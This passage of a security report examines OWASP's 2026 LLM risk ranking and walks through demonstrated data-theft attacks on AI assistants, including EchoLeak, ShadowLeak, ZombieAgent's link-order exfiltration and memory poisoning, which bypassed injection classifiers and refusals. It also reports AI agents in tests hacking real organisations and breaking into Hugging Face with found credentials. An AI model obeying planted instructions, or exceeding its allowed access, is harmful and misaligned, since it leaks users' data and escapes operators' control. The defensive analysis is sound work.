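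| Excessive agency | 62 | 70 | 64.0 | 66.0 | 68.0 |
| Misinformation | 15 | 85 | 32.5 | 50.0 | 67.5 |

With 75% of the weight on the vote, prompt injection narrowly ranks first. With 50% it ranks third, and with 25% it ranks last. If all the weight were on incidents, misinformation would rank first.

More generally, if *w* is the weight of the vote, prompt injection stays ahead of a rival only if:

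*w* × (its lead in the vote) > (1 − *w*) × (its deficit in the incidents)

With the vote weighted at 75% and incidents at 25%, a risk that trails another in incidents still ranks above it if its lead in the vote is more than a third of that deficit. In the example, prompt injection leads sensitive information disclosure by 30 points in the vote and trails it by 75 in incidents. A third of 75 is 25, so prompt injection stays ahead. The two would tie if the vote's weight were about 71%, and at 70% prompt injection would be second.

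No calculation can give the correct weight because, as Patel also points out, the vote reflects what worries practitioners, while the incident records show what has already gone wrong. There are good reasons to favour the vote, because agents are spreading quickly, so last year's harms may be a poor guide to next year's, and the records are patchy. But since opinion makes up three-quarters of the ranking, the ranking can't be evidence that the opinion is right.

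### Is the low count a sign of good defence?

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defence effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's report: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". If this is right, the number of recorded incidents understates the danger of prompt injection.

This could well be true, but a low count is what one would expect under several other explanations as well. An attack enters a public database as prompt injection only if somebody attempts it, it succeeds, someone notices and reports it, and whoever sorts the report files it under prompt injection. If any of these steps is rare, the count will be low. The invented figures below describe four very different years that would each leave 50 records:

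| Reason for the low count | Attempts | Share that succeed | Successful attacks | Share noticed and reported | Share filed as prompt injection | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 50 |
| Few attackers | 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 50 |
| Poor detection or reporting | 500,000 | 20% | 100,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 50 |
| Filing under consequences | 50,000 | 20% | 10,000 | 10% | 5% | 50 |

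The number of successful attacks differs a hundredfold between these cases. A company that took the low number of recorded incidents as good news would be badly wrong in the third case.

#### Strong defences

The best systems resist most attacks, but Gray Swan's tests also found models on which attacks usually succeeded. If many people were attacking, companies that use such models without further protection should be having many incidents, however well "mature teams" defend themselves. The defence effect can explain the low number of recorded incidents only if those companies are few, have been lucky or have not reported their incidents.

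It is also hard to reconcile with the project's other statements. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, the protection must come mainly from the software around the model, such as limits on what an agent may do. Yet OWASP has just raised excessive agency to third place because so many agents lack those limits. Some companies may have the limits while others don't, but then the records should again include incidents at the companies without them.

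Companies also work hard to prevent leaks of confidential data, yet sensitive information disclosure is still high in the incident count, so heavy spending on defence doesn't always keep a risk out of the databases. A flaw can be listed in a vulnerability database without a successful attack on a company, since a researcher can report one found in a private test. Defences inside the product could reduce such reports, but a customer's own filter would not.

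One could test the defence effect by comparing companies that have similar assistants and receive similar mail but have different levels of protection. If the effect is the main reason few incidents are recorded, the poorly protected companies should suffer many more successful attacks.

#### Few attackers

Criminals may have easier methods than prompt injection. Stolen passwords and fraudulent emails to humans already work, even against companies that have no AI assistant. Attackers who use prompt injection also have to guess about the target's assistant, which Gray Swan's contestants did not have to do.

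Citadelo writes that exploitation of prompt injection in live systems is becoming rarer. OWASP's figures can't show such a decline, because OWASP has counted incidents only once.

The most useful measurement would be the number of attempts, whether or not they succeed. Researchers could set up decoy mailboxes, connect them to assistants that have no real data, and count the messages that contain instructions for an AI system. Companies could search their incoming mail for the same thing. Sellers of prompt filters already see many attempts, though they have an interest in finding a lot of them. If attempts were rare, prompt injection would still need controls because attempts could become more common, but it might not need to come first.

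#### Poor detection or reporting

A well-executed attack leaves the user with a normal-looking answer. In the example, the company might learn months later that a competitor has the Project A files, without knowing that its email assistant sent them. Even if it finds out, it has little reason to publish the embarrassing details.

Investigators could use tool-call logs to find out how much prompt injection goes unnoticed. They could take a sample of old logs from many companies, look for messages and file transfers that no employee requested, and trace each one back to the text the model had read. This would take a lot of work, and it would be impossible at companies that keep no logs.

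#### Filing under consequences

OWASP's description of how its ten risks fit together makes this explanation quite likely. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes a diagram of three concentric rings. The outer ring contains the ways an attack can get in, which are prompt injection, supply chain and poisoning. The middle ring contains weaknesses that make an attack worse, including excessive agency. The centre contains the eventual harms, which are the loss of confidential data, runaway consumption and misinformation.

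The theft of the Project A files involves all three rings. A planted sentence reaches the assistant, the assistant's unnecessary permission to write to strangers makes the sentence dangerous, and the company loses its data. Whoever reports the theft will probably call it a data leak, because the loss is the part they can see. If each record counts towards only one risk, the theft may not be counted under prompt injection, even though prompt injection started it.

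Risks at the centre should then have many records and those at the edge few. OWASP found roughly this pattern. Sensitive information disclosure and misinformation, both at the centre, are high in the incident count, and prompt injection, at the edge, is low. The fit isn't perfect, because unbounded consumption is also at the centre, but voters rather than incidents drove its rise. Many leaks and false answers also involve no attacker, so the missing injections may not all be recorded under those headings.

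This is the easiest explanation to test, because OWASP already has the records. Several people could reread a random sample from the categories for leaks and excessive agency, and record the cause of each case separately from its consequence. If a fifth of the leaks had begun with planted text, labelling would largely explain the low count, but if hardly any had, the other explanations would become more likely.

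The low count does not by itself show that defences work, although some commentary concludes that it does. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), for instance, treats the count as a measure of how much companies spend on defence. Strong defences probably explain part of it, but how incidents are filed and poor detection are at least as plausible, and these explanations have very different implications for a company deciding whether its protection is enough.

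### Misinformation: low in the vote, high in the record

The opposite happened with misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data. Invicti calls this the widest gap in the list. The incident data raised misinformation two places, from ninth to seventh, and the weight given to the vote kept it from rising further.

Misinformation here means false, incomplete or misleading output that is credible enough to affect a decision. It can occur without an attacker. Suppose a customer asks when Project A will be finished, and the email assistant replies "in March" although no email gives a date. The customer plans around March, and the company has either a contractual problem or an angry client. In Invicti's example, a programming assistant reports a critical flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it.

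The project leads think the risk has grown because software now acts on what models produce. A person may notice when a chatbot gives a false answer, but an agent may use the same answer to choose its next action. The countermeasures Citadelo lists from the new edition follow from this: an application should check a claim against a reliable source before acting on it, and should keep generating claims separate from carrying out actions.

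The voters may have rated mistakes with no attacker so low because they are mostly people who attack and defend systems, and may not see such mistakes as a security problem. NIST's definitions support including these mistakes, as the incident count does, because they treat errors and equipment failures as threats too.

However, the record probably exaggerates misinformation and may understate prompt injection, because false answers are easier to notice than successful injections, which are often designed to be invisible. Someone who receives a false answer can take a screenshot and complain, and an embarrassing case may reach the press and then a database of AI harms. The choice of sources also matters, because OWASP included a database of AI harms, which will naturally contain many harmful mistakes. If it had used only vulnerability databases, misinformation might have ranked much lower.

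OWASP takes few incidents of prompt injection as a sign that the risk is greater than it looks, and many incidents of misinformation as a sign that the risk is greater than voters believe. Each reading is reasonable by itself, but together they mean that hardly any result could have counted as evidence for ranking a risk lower. OWASP could avoid this by stating before the next edition how many incidents, from which sources, would make it move prompt injection down.

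None of the eight risks in PurpleSec's tiers covers misinformation, which is an awkward omission. The closest is inconsistent outputs between models, which is on the watch list.

### Excessive agency: where the vote and the record agree

Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, and both the votes and the recorded incidents support that rise. In OWASP's September announcement (OWASP, 2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk where votes and incidents match most clearly. According to Citadelo, OWASP's report names sensitive information disclosure instead. Both risks' placements have better support than prompt injection's first place.

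The agreement between the votes and the incident records is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because voters read about incidents before they vote. Still, they presumably read about prompt injection and misinformation too, and the two sources disagreed on those risks.

OWASP traces excessive agency to three causes, and Citadelo illustrates each with a tool much like the email assistant. The tool summarises email, so it only needs to read it. If it can also send email, it has excessive functionality. If it can send as any employee, not just the one using it, it has excessive permissions. If it sends without asking the employee to confirm, it has excessive autonomy. Each of these makes prompt injection much more harmful. They are also dangerous without it, because an assistant that misunderstands a request could send the wrong file to the wrong person.

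Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the ranking. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs a good deal of agency to find and repair its own security gaps, and that cutting it back will leave companies less secure. This may be right for an agent whose job is to repair software, but it is a poor argument for letting an email summariser write to strangers. OWASP already allows for this difference by defining agency as excessive only if the task doesn't need it.

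Jeremy London of Keeper Security gives a more ordinary reason for the rise. Most early LLM applications only answered questions, but by 2026 many could open files and use other programs, so the same weakness now does more damage.

### Whose worries does the vote measure?

Respondents to the Irish NCSC's small survey of public bodies were far more concerned about shadow AI than about prompt injection. They run organisations in which staff use AI tools, so it isn't surprising that they worry about their staff. OWASP's voters mostly build, test or defend LLM applications, which helps explain why they worry about attacks on software.

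The two groups also considered different sets of risks. OWASP's list covers weaknesses in applications, so its top ten omits shadow AI, insider misuse, regulatory non-compliance, algorithmic bias and lack of auditability. OWASP's voters judged prompt injection more serious than nine other weaknesses in LLM applications, but their ranking gives no reason to put prompt injection above insider misuse, which is in the same tier, or above any risk in the governance tier. Of PurpleSec's other placements, the list supports only that of data exfiltration, and only to some extent, by ranking sensitive information disclosure second.

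### Using the list in one organisation

A general list is most useful for checking what a company has forgotten. In *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, published on the Taiwanese technology site iThome, Eric (2026) describes trying to name the main risks before opening the new edition. Eric named prompt injection, excessive permissions and revealing too much information, which covered four of the ten entries. Eric missed supply chain, poisoning, misinformation and unbounded consumption after thinking only about what happens during a single request. A security team could try the same exercise in half an hour.

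The list is less useful for deciding what to do first, because it ranks the risks without showing how far apart they are. The order also depends on how OWASP divides the risks into entries. Eric's "revealing too much" corresponds to two entries, one for leaks of data and one for leaks of hidden instructions, and a single broader entry might have ranked higher than either.

Most importantly, OWASP's list isn't tailored to any particular company. The archive assistant runs on a stand-alone computer and receives no text from outsiders, so prompt injection belongs near the bottom of its list. A public chatbot that answers questions about opening hours and has no tools or private data can leak almost nothing but can still give false answers, so its owner should probably start with misinformation and then limit the computing costs anyone can run up. The email assistant reads strangers' messages,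 holds confidential files and can send mail. For that system, OWASP's first three places are a sensible starting order even if attacks turn out to be rare, because any stranger can email it for free and the possible loss is large.

The email assistant also falls partly outside the list. OWASP now says a company should consult OWASP's separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025, once a model has tools and memory and can affect other systems.

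Eric draws a more practical method from OWASP's diagram of rings, in which a company plans from the centre outward even though attacks move inward. The company first decides which of the harms at the centre it could least tolerate, then looks for the weaknesses that would let an attack get that far. The company in the example would start from the loss of confidential files and soon reach the assistant's permission to write to outsiders. Eric also found that the countermeasures for six of the ten entries, including the top three, rely on the same few measures, such as giving a system only the permissions it needs and checking its output before other software uses it. A company that starts with these measures doesn't need to settle the exact order of those six entries.

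## How do AI systems leak data to attackers?

Data exfiltration is an outcome, and prompt injection is one of several ways to cause it, though not every injection leaks data. An attacker can also steal a password, exploit a bug in a website or break into a supplier.

PurpleSec's top tier lists both the attack method and the resulting data leak, so a single event can appear in it twice. For example, Microsoft's advisory on EchoLeak, a flaw in its 365 Copilot assistant, says that "AI command injection" lets an attacker "disclose information over a network" (quoted in The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*).

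Suppose a company has 13 incidents in a year. Six are injections that leak data, three are injections that do other harm, and four are leaks that involve no injection. A risk register with one line per risk would show nine injections and ten leaks, or 19 entries for 13 incidents. If each of the six overlapping incidents cost €10,000, adding up the two lines would overstate the year's losses by €60,000. The company can avoid this by giving each incident one line, with separate columns for the route and the outcome.

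### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent. The agent can access private data, it reads content that an attacker could have written, and it can send data outside the system.

The email assistant has all three. Taking away any one of them breaks the path from the stranger's email to the stolen files:

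| What the company removes | How it could do so | Why the theft fails | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Connect the assistant only to a mailbox for public enquiries | The assistant has no Project A files to send | Answers that draw on internal documents |
| Untrusted content | Let the assistant read only text that trusted staff wrote | The attacker's text never enters the context window | Help with customers' mail |
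| A way out | Block every channel from the assistant to outsiders | The LLM may follow the planted instruction, but the files stay inside | Automatic replies to customers and web searches |

Each of these is harder than it looks. A colleague may forward a stranger's message, which brings the untrusted text back in. Willison points out that, besides email, data can leave through any tool that can request a web page, load an image or offer the user a link to click, because the web address can contain the stolen text. An assistant that isn't allowed to write to outside addresses can therefore still leak the Project A files if it can browse the web.

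Breaking the trifecta also prevents only theft, not deleted messages or false summaries.

Willison writes that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent with all three capabilities. That was fair in June 2025, but the best models now resist most attempts in tests. The trifecta is still useful because it identifies the systems where a single successful attack would do serious damage, whatever the success rate.

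Willison lists 14 AI products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator in February 2025, in which this kind of theft was possible. The vendors controlled the whole product, so they could fix almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data left. Customers who combine tools from different suppliers don't have this protection, because each tool may be harmless until it is connected to the others. A single tool can also make theft possible. A connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, could read public comments, open private code and publish changes.

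### Four leaks that researchers demonstrated

Researchers at Aim Labs showed that the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot needed only one email and no click. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* traces how the attack got past several defences in turn, including Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts and a safeguard that removes links. Aim Labs told Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Customers didn't have to do anything. There are no known victims, and Microsoft said that no attacker reached sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

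Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that collects material for a report. In a test, the security company connected Deep Research to a Gmail inbox and planted one email containing a malicious request. When the user asked for a report on the day's emails, Deep Research sent personal details from another message to Radware's server. The first versions of the email failed because Deep Research recognised the request as malicious. After several rounds of revision, the attack succeeded every time in repeated tests. Radware mentions no victims. It reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

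EchoLeak leaked data when the assistant displayed something on the user's side. ShadowLeak, a later attack, sent data straight from OpenAI's servers to the attacker's. A company's own web filter could not detect this because the data never crossed the company's network.

OpenAI next stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, so that it could no longer add stolen text to a link. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way around this defence. The researchers gave the agent a set of finished links and had it spell out the data by choosing which to open, so the attacker could read the data from the order in which the requests arrived.

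Radware also planted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory through a shared file, and data then leaked in every later conversation. The attack could also spread by collecting addresses from the victim's inbox and sending them the same message. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025, 81 days after the first report. According to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, the fix restricts which links from emails the agent may open. This is a better kind of defence than the previous one because it limits where data can go rather than what a link may look like.

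Radware again reports only its own demonstrations. However, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs an incident monitor whose entry *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) states that data thefts "had already occurred". The entry's text is labelled "AI generated" and gives no victim or source for the thefts. Most likely, a model misread a report of a demonstration. Incident counts based on such a database will wrongly include this demonstration as a crime.

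*Reprompt*, by the security company Varonis, shows that one click on a genuine Microsoft link could make the consumer version of Copilot run a prompt the user had never typed. The attacker's server then sent further instructions, and the leak continued even if the user closed the chat. Copilot's safeguard against sending out private information checked only the first web request. Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). Despite that headline, Varonis describes no real theft. The flaw did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, but in June 2026 Varonis announced SearchLeak, a similar attack on Copilot's enterprise search. Varonis considers SearchLeak more dangerous for organisations because the assistant there can read whatever its user can.

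None of these attacks has a known victim, which is fairly weak evidence that criminals did not use them much. The vulnerable period lasted about four months for EchoLeak, seven weeks for ShadowLeak and eleven weeks for ZombieAgent, counting only from the day the vendor learned of the flaw. The researchers also designed the attacks to be invisible to users, so victims would probably not have noticed.

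### Demonstrations, accidents and crimes in 2026

Most of the newer cases are demonstrations too. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, November 2026) reported dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Researchers at Alt Security found the flaws in controlled experiments, which included getting past security checks in software from Amazon Web Services. Developers had released fixes for the five flaws that Alt Security had made public, but many of the others were still unfixed. Alt Security did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems. Willison had warned about MCP for a different reason, which is that it encourages people to combine the trifecta's three capabilities themselves. A company that uses MCP should worry about both problems,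 because an assistant with all three capabilities could leak data even if the MCP software had no flaws.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had accidentally hacked real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents* explains that the instructions described a simulated environment without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the machines online. Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner, Irregular, knew until later monitoring revealed it. Blocking outbound connections would have contained the models whatever they had been told about their environment. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* reports that Anthropic promised closer monitoring and stronger containment but did not commit to testing on fully disconnected machines.

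Hostile attacks have also been recorded, but they took other routes. Anthropic's *Disrupting AI espionage* describes a campaign in which attackers used an AI model to try to break into technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. This kind of attack can work even if the victim has no AI assistant. In 2026 unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos through a chain of suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the access to a breach at Mercor, a company that handles data for AI developers, and that breach to an earlier one at LiteLLM, whose software connects applications to models.

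### McKinsey's Lilli: an old flaw in a new system

Consultants at McKinsey use an internal AI platform called Lilli to search the firm's research and discuss client work. On 28 February 2026, an AI agent built by the security startup CodeWall found a way into Lilli's database.

CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* says the agent began with public technical documentation, which listed more than 200 addresses where programs could send requests to Lilli. Twenty-two of them required no login. One of these stored users' searches in the database and was open to SQL injection. The software used parameterised queries for the text users typed but pasted the data field names directly into the SQL command. The flaw had existed for more than two years.

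CodeWall says the agent could read and change the whole database within two hours, including 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. CodeWall told McKinsey on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the unprotected addresses the next day. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the flaw but says an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else had accessed client data.

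*CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (Kiledjian, 2026) resolves much of this dispute by separating data that was reachable, data that was accessed, and data that was verifiably taken. CodeWall's large numbers describe what was reachable, while McKinsey's denial concerns access, so both can be true. CodeWall says it looked at no more than it needed to confirm the flaws. It does describe reading employees' search histories, but McKinsey's denial covers only client data.

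Kiledjian finds the flaw credible but the claimed scale unproven, because CodeWall published no screenshots or other technical proof. Kiledjian also doubts that McKinsey's disclosure policy, which invites researchers to report flaws, permitted anyone to explore a live database. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that he believes the policy authorised the test. He also said that McKinsey's staff had read and amended the blog post before publication. If they did, they could have objected to the numbers, which makes a gross exaggeration less likely. But CodeWall had an obvious motive to make the story dramatic, because it sells such automated attacks as a testing service.

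The break-in did not depend on an LLM's inability to separate instructions from data. Rajat Rai, a security director at the sports platform Dream11, told The Stack that it "wasn't an AI vulnerability at its core". The possible consequences were newer, because Lilli's standing instructions were in the same database. An attacker could have rewritten them and changed the advice that tens of thousands of consultants received. CodeWall claims that such a change would leave no trace. Kiledjian calls this too absolute, because a company that keeps database logs and old versions of its instructions could detect the change.

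The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Incident 1412*, although the only known intruder was a researcher. Counts that draw on such databases, as OWASP's does, need a column that identifies the intruder.

### Anthropic: a way in through suppliers

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral told Anthropic that it had entered the company's internal systems. Anthropic runs a bug bounty, which invites outsiders to look for flaws and pays them for what they find. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in through ordinary business software made by other companies. They reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and workplace messages on Slack.

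Anthropic confirmed the access but says it was limited to some sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. The company says Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with its models, the models' code or their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Inc. Russia, summarising a Washington Post report, adds that Anthropic found no sign of any other intruder and switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed repairs. Cathedral had first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software, without success.

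Cathedral presents the breach as a warning that weaknesses in everyday software can compromise even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replies that Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications and broke the bounty rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, as good research practice requires, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Cathedral gains from alarm because it sells security services to the US government, while Anthropic had reasons to play the matter down shortly before its stock market debut.

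Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Post. Stamos called the problem serious and said Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, but also said that connected outside software is a difficulty for the whole industry. That seems the fairest reading. The loss of salary records and internal chats is real, but much less serious than the loss of model weights would be.

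### How much of the danger is new?

EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent used prompt injection, which is a new attack route. The routes into Lilli and Anthropic were old, and either could have exposed a company with no AI system.

But AI makes the old routes more dangerous in two ways. First, each flaw can expose more data, because companies collect documents for an assistant to search and often keep every conversation. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* discusses another case, in which someone left databases containing voice recordings unprotected, and calls it a familiar mistake made worse by logging every interaction. Second, AI makes flaws cheaper to find. Price told The Stack that the attack on Lilli cost $20 in model usage, and a widely used scanner had missed the same flaw. Attackers may therefore soon exploit small website flaws that have caused no harm for years.

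The cases support a high rank for data exfiltration more firmly than for prompt injection. This is partly because exfiltration is an outcome with five routes, of which prompt injection is one, and such an outcome will nearly always look worse than any single route to it. Eric's method of planning from the harms outward avoids this problem because it compares harms only with other harms before turning to the routes.

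### Controls that work on more than one route

Controlling outbound traffic, which many companies think of first, works well against a hijacked assistant but poorly against a break-in like the one at McKinsey. There, the data would have left as replies to the intruder's own requests, which a rule that stops the server from contacting unknown addresses does not block.

| Control | Hijacked assistant | Flaw in a website or database | Intrusion through a supplier |
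|---|---|---|---|
| Allow connections only to approved destinations | Closes the way out, if it applies where the assistant runs | Little help when data leaves in ordinary replies | Little help if the supplier already holds the data |
| Give each system access to less data | Reduces the loss | Reduces the loss | Reduces the loss |
| Delete old chats and files | Reduces the loss | Reduces the loss | Reduces the loss |
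| Require a login at every entrance | No help, because the assistant is already inside | Would have shut outsiders out of the flaw in Lilli | Helps only if the supplier's software enforces it |
| Limit and monitor how much anyone can read | Can catch bulk theft | Can catch bulk theft | Can catch bulk theft |

Limiting what AI systems can access and store is probably the most worthwhile measure here, since it helps against every leak route and doesn't depend on detecting an attack. Varonis likewise tells vendors to give assistants as little access as possible and to treat them like insiders, with audits and alerts for unusual behaviour. Radware recommends monitoring whether an agent's actions match what the user asked for. That could help, but Radware sells protection for agents, and such a monitor can make mistakes like any other filter.

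A list of approved destinations must apply on the vendor's servers if the assistant runs there, as ShadowLeak showed, so a customer may depend on settings that the vendor provides. A destination is also safe only if outsiders can't read what arrives. Data can still leak through an approved site where anyone can open an account or where the assistant can post publicly.

The company with the email assistant could first turn off web browsing and automatic image loading while the assistant has the mailbox open. It could then limit outgoing mail to addresses the employee has approved, and stop the assistant from opening the Project A folder for anyone who doesn't work on the project. These changes might take a day. The company could also list every outside program that can read its mail and files, and disconnect the ones nobody uses. That will take longer, but it also covers the route that Cathedral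 used.

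## How much harm comes from people and agents with legitimate access?

Unlike outside attackers, employees and any agents working with their permissions can already open the Project A files. PurpleSec puts the harm these insiders do in its top tier as "insider misuse", but that term covers three kinds of behaviour that need different responses.

Careless disclosure means putting data where the wrong people can read it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found 14 working credentials on the public internet for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents then used them to break into the platform. Whoever exposed the credentials presumably did so by accident.

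Shadow AI usually involves someone who just wants to get work done. In March 2025 a contractor for the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority, an Australian state agency, uploaded a spreadsheet about applicants for a flood recovery programme to ChatGPT, which the agency had not authorised. The agency later said the upload could affect up to 3,000 people.

Deliberate abuse means knowingly using access against the people who granted it. One negotiator was supposed to help victims of ransomware (software that locks up data until the owner pays) but betrayed them and received a 70-month sentence, according to a headline listed in ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026). Better training might have stopped the contractor, but the negotiator surely knew the rules.

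### How often insiders cause breaches

The largest count is in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon, a telecoms company with its own security investigators, uses its own cases, public disclosures and records from almost a hundred contributors such as insurers and law enforcement. It calls an event a breach only if data is confirmed to have reached an unauthorised party, so files that were merely exposed don't count.

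Staff mistakes caused 1,750 of these breaches, or about 7.7%. Staff who misused their access caused 766, or about 3.4%, and most of them meant no harm. The motive was convenience in 60% of the misuse cases, as when an employee emails company data to a personal account to work from home. It was money in 33%, espionage in 4% and a grudge in 4%. If these shares hold for all 766 cases, misuse for money, espionage or a grudge caused at most 1.4% of all breaches.

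The true share is probably higher, because insiders who steal data often use access they need for their jobs, so the theft is hard to spot. Misuse has fallen from about 8% of breaches in Verizon's 2024 edition, but this doesn't show that staff have become more honest. Verizon says some of the fall may come from changes in who contributes data. It also began collecting more records in bulk from ransomware and extortion campaigns, which reduces every other category's share.

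Verizon's data on AI tools comes from data-loss filters, programs that check what leaves a company's computers and flag or block confidential material. Verizon found that 45% of employees use AI on a work device at least once every 15 days, up from 15% a year earlier. Of those who use AI on work devices, 67% use non-company accounts, down from 72%. The number of people using such accounts still rose because many more employees now use AI. In a company of 1,000 people, the figures work out to about 300 regular users with non-company accounts, up from about 110 a year earlier.

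The filters flagged 858,440 events in which staff sent data to AI tools. Source code was by far the most common type of data, and 3.2% of the events, or about 27,000, involved research or technical documents. Shadow AI was the third most common careless action in a set of 4.3 million flagged events, and its share had quadrupled in a year. If that set includes the 858,440 events, about one flagged event in five involved an AI tool. Unauthorised AI browser extensions often collect the pages a user visits, including internal ones, so some data also leaves without anyone pasting it. In the average company, more than 15% of users had installed such an extension.

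These figures show that the behaviour is common, but they don't give the rate a security team would want, the percentage of employees who disclose something confidential each month. Verizon doesn't say how many people were behind the flagged events. A flagged upload also doesn't show that anyone outside the company read the data or used it to do harm.

### What shadow AI adds to the cost of a breach

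The best-known cost figures come from the *Cost of a Data Breach Report*, which the Ponemon Institute researches and IBM (2026) sponsors and analyses. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. ComplexDiscovery points out that IBM sells the identity, encryption and automation products that the findings favour.

Shadow AI incidents occurred at 43% of these organisations, compared with 20% in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), the first edition to study the subject. About half of the incidents in the 2026 edition led to data loss or compromise, and about one in five led to a regulatory fine. Each edition uses a different sample, so the increase doesn't show that any particular company got worse.

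Breaches involving shadow AI cost $5.39 million on average, up from $4.63 million in the previous year's report, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

A better comparison starts from the average for all breaches in 2026, $4.99 million. That average already includes the shadow AI cases. If 43% of breaches cost $5.39 million each, the other 57% must have cost:

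(4.99 − 0.43 × 5.39) / 0.57 ≈ $4.69 million

If the 43% and the $5.39 million refer to the same breaches, the gap is about $700,000. This is close to the $670,000 that high levels of shadow AI added in the 2025 edition, according to ITPro's *AI breaches aren’t just a scare story any more*.

A company would not necessarily save $700,000 by getting rid of shadow AI. A large company has more staff to try unapproved tools and more customer records to lose, so its breaches would cost more even if nobody used the tools. A company that doesn't know which AI tools its staff use may also be unaware of its old servers. IBM measures each factor separately and doesn't adjust for such differences. The costs are also estimates from interviews, and Ponemon did not choose the sample at random. Since every organisation in the sample had a breach, the study can't show whether shadow AI makes a breach more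 likely.

Ponemon also studied insider incidents for DTEX, which sells software for detecting them. Lopez, in *Shadow AI-Linked Data Breaches Increase Costs and Insider Incident Losses*, reports that organisations with at least 500 staff lost an average of $19.5 million a year to insider incidents, and that negligence was the most expensive type. This figure covers all of an organisation's insider incidents in a year, so it can't be compared with IBM's cost per breach.

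Deliberate abuse is rare but costs somewhat more than the average breach. In IBM's 2025 data breach report, attacks by malicious insiders cost an average of $4.9 million, more than any other type of attack, according to ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* (2025). The average breach that year cost $4.44 million.

### Bans, approved tools, filters, access limits and training

| Response | Careless disclosure | Unapproved tools | Deliberate abuse |
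|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI tools | Little effect on misdirected email or exposed files | Stops cautious staff, and may push others to personal phones | Little effect |
| Approved alternative | Keeps some mistakes inside a checked system | Removes the main reason to go elsewhere | No effect |
| Data-loss filter | Catches recognisable data | Catches recognisable data on work devices | Catches careless thieves |
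| Access limits | Reduce what anyone can disclose | Reduce what anyone can paste | Reduce what anyone can steal |
| Training | Helps people who didn't know the risk | Helps if staff also have a usable alternative | Little effect |

These entries are based mostly on reasoning, because neither IBM nor Verizon measured how much any of the five responses reduces leaks. Access limits come closest to having evidence. IBM associates identity and access management (the systems that control who can open what) with breaches that cost about $226,000 less than average. This is also only a correlation, since well-run companies probably have both better access controls and cheaper breaches.

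A ban is the quickest response, but it does little unless the company can tell whether people obey it. ComplexDiscovery notes that a memo won't reveal which analyst is pasting customer records into a chatbot, but network monitoring, login records and expense claims for AI subscriptions might. Only 29% of the organisations in IBM's study regularly audited for unapproved AI, down from 34% a year earlier. Verizon's filters cover only company devices, so if a ban drove staff to use their own phones, the figures could improve while the leaks continued.

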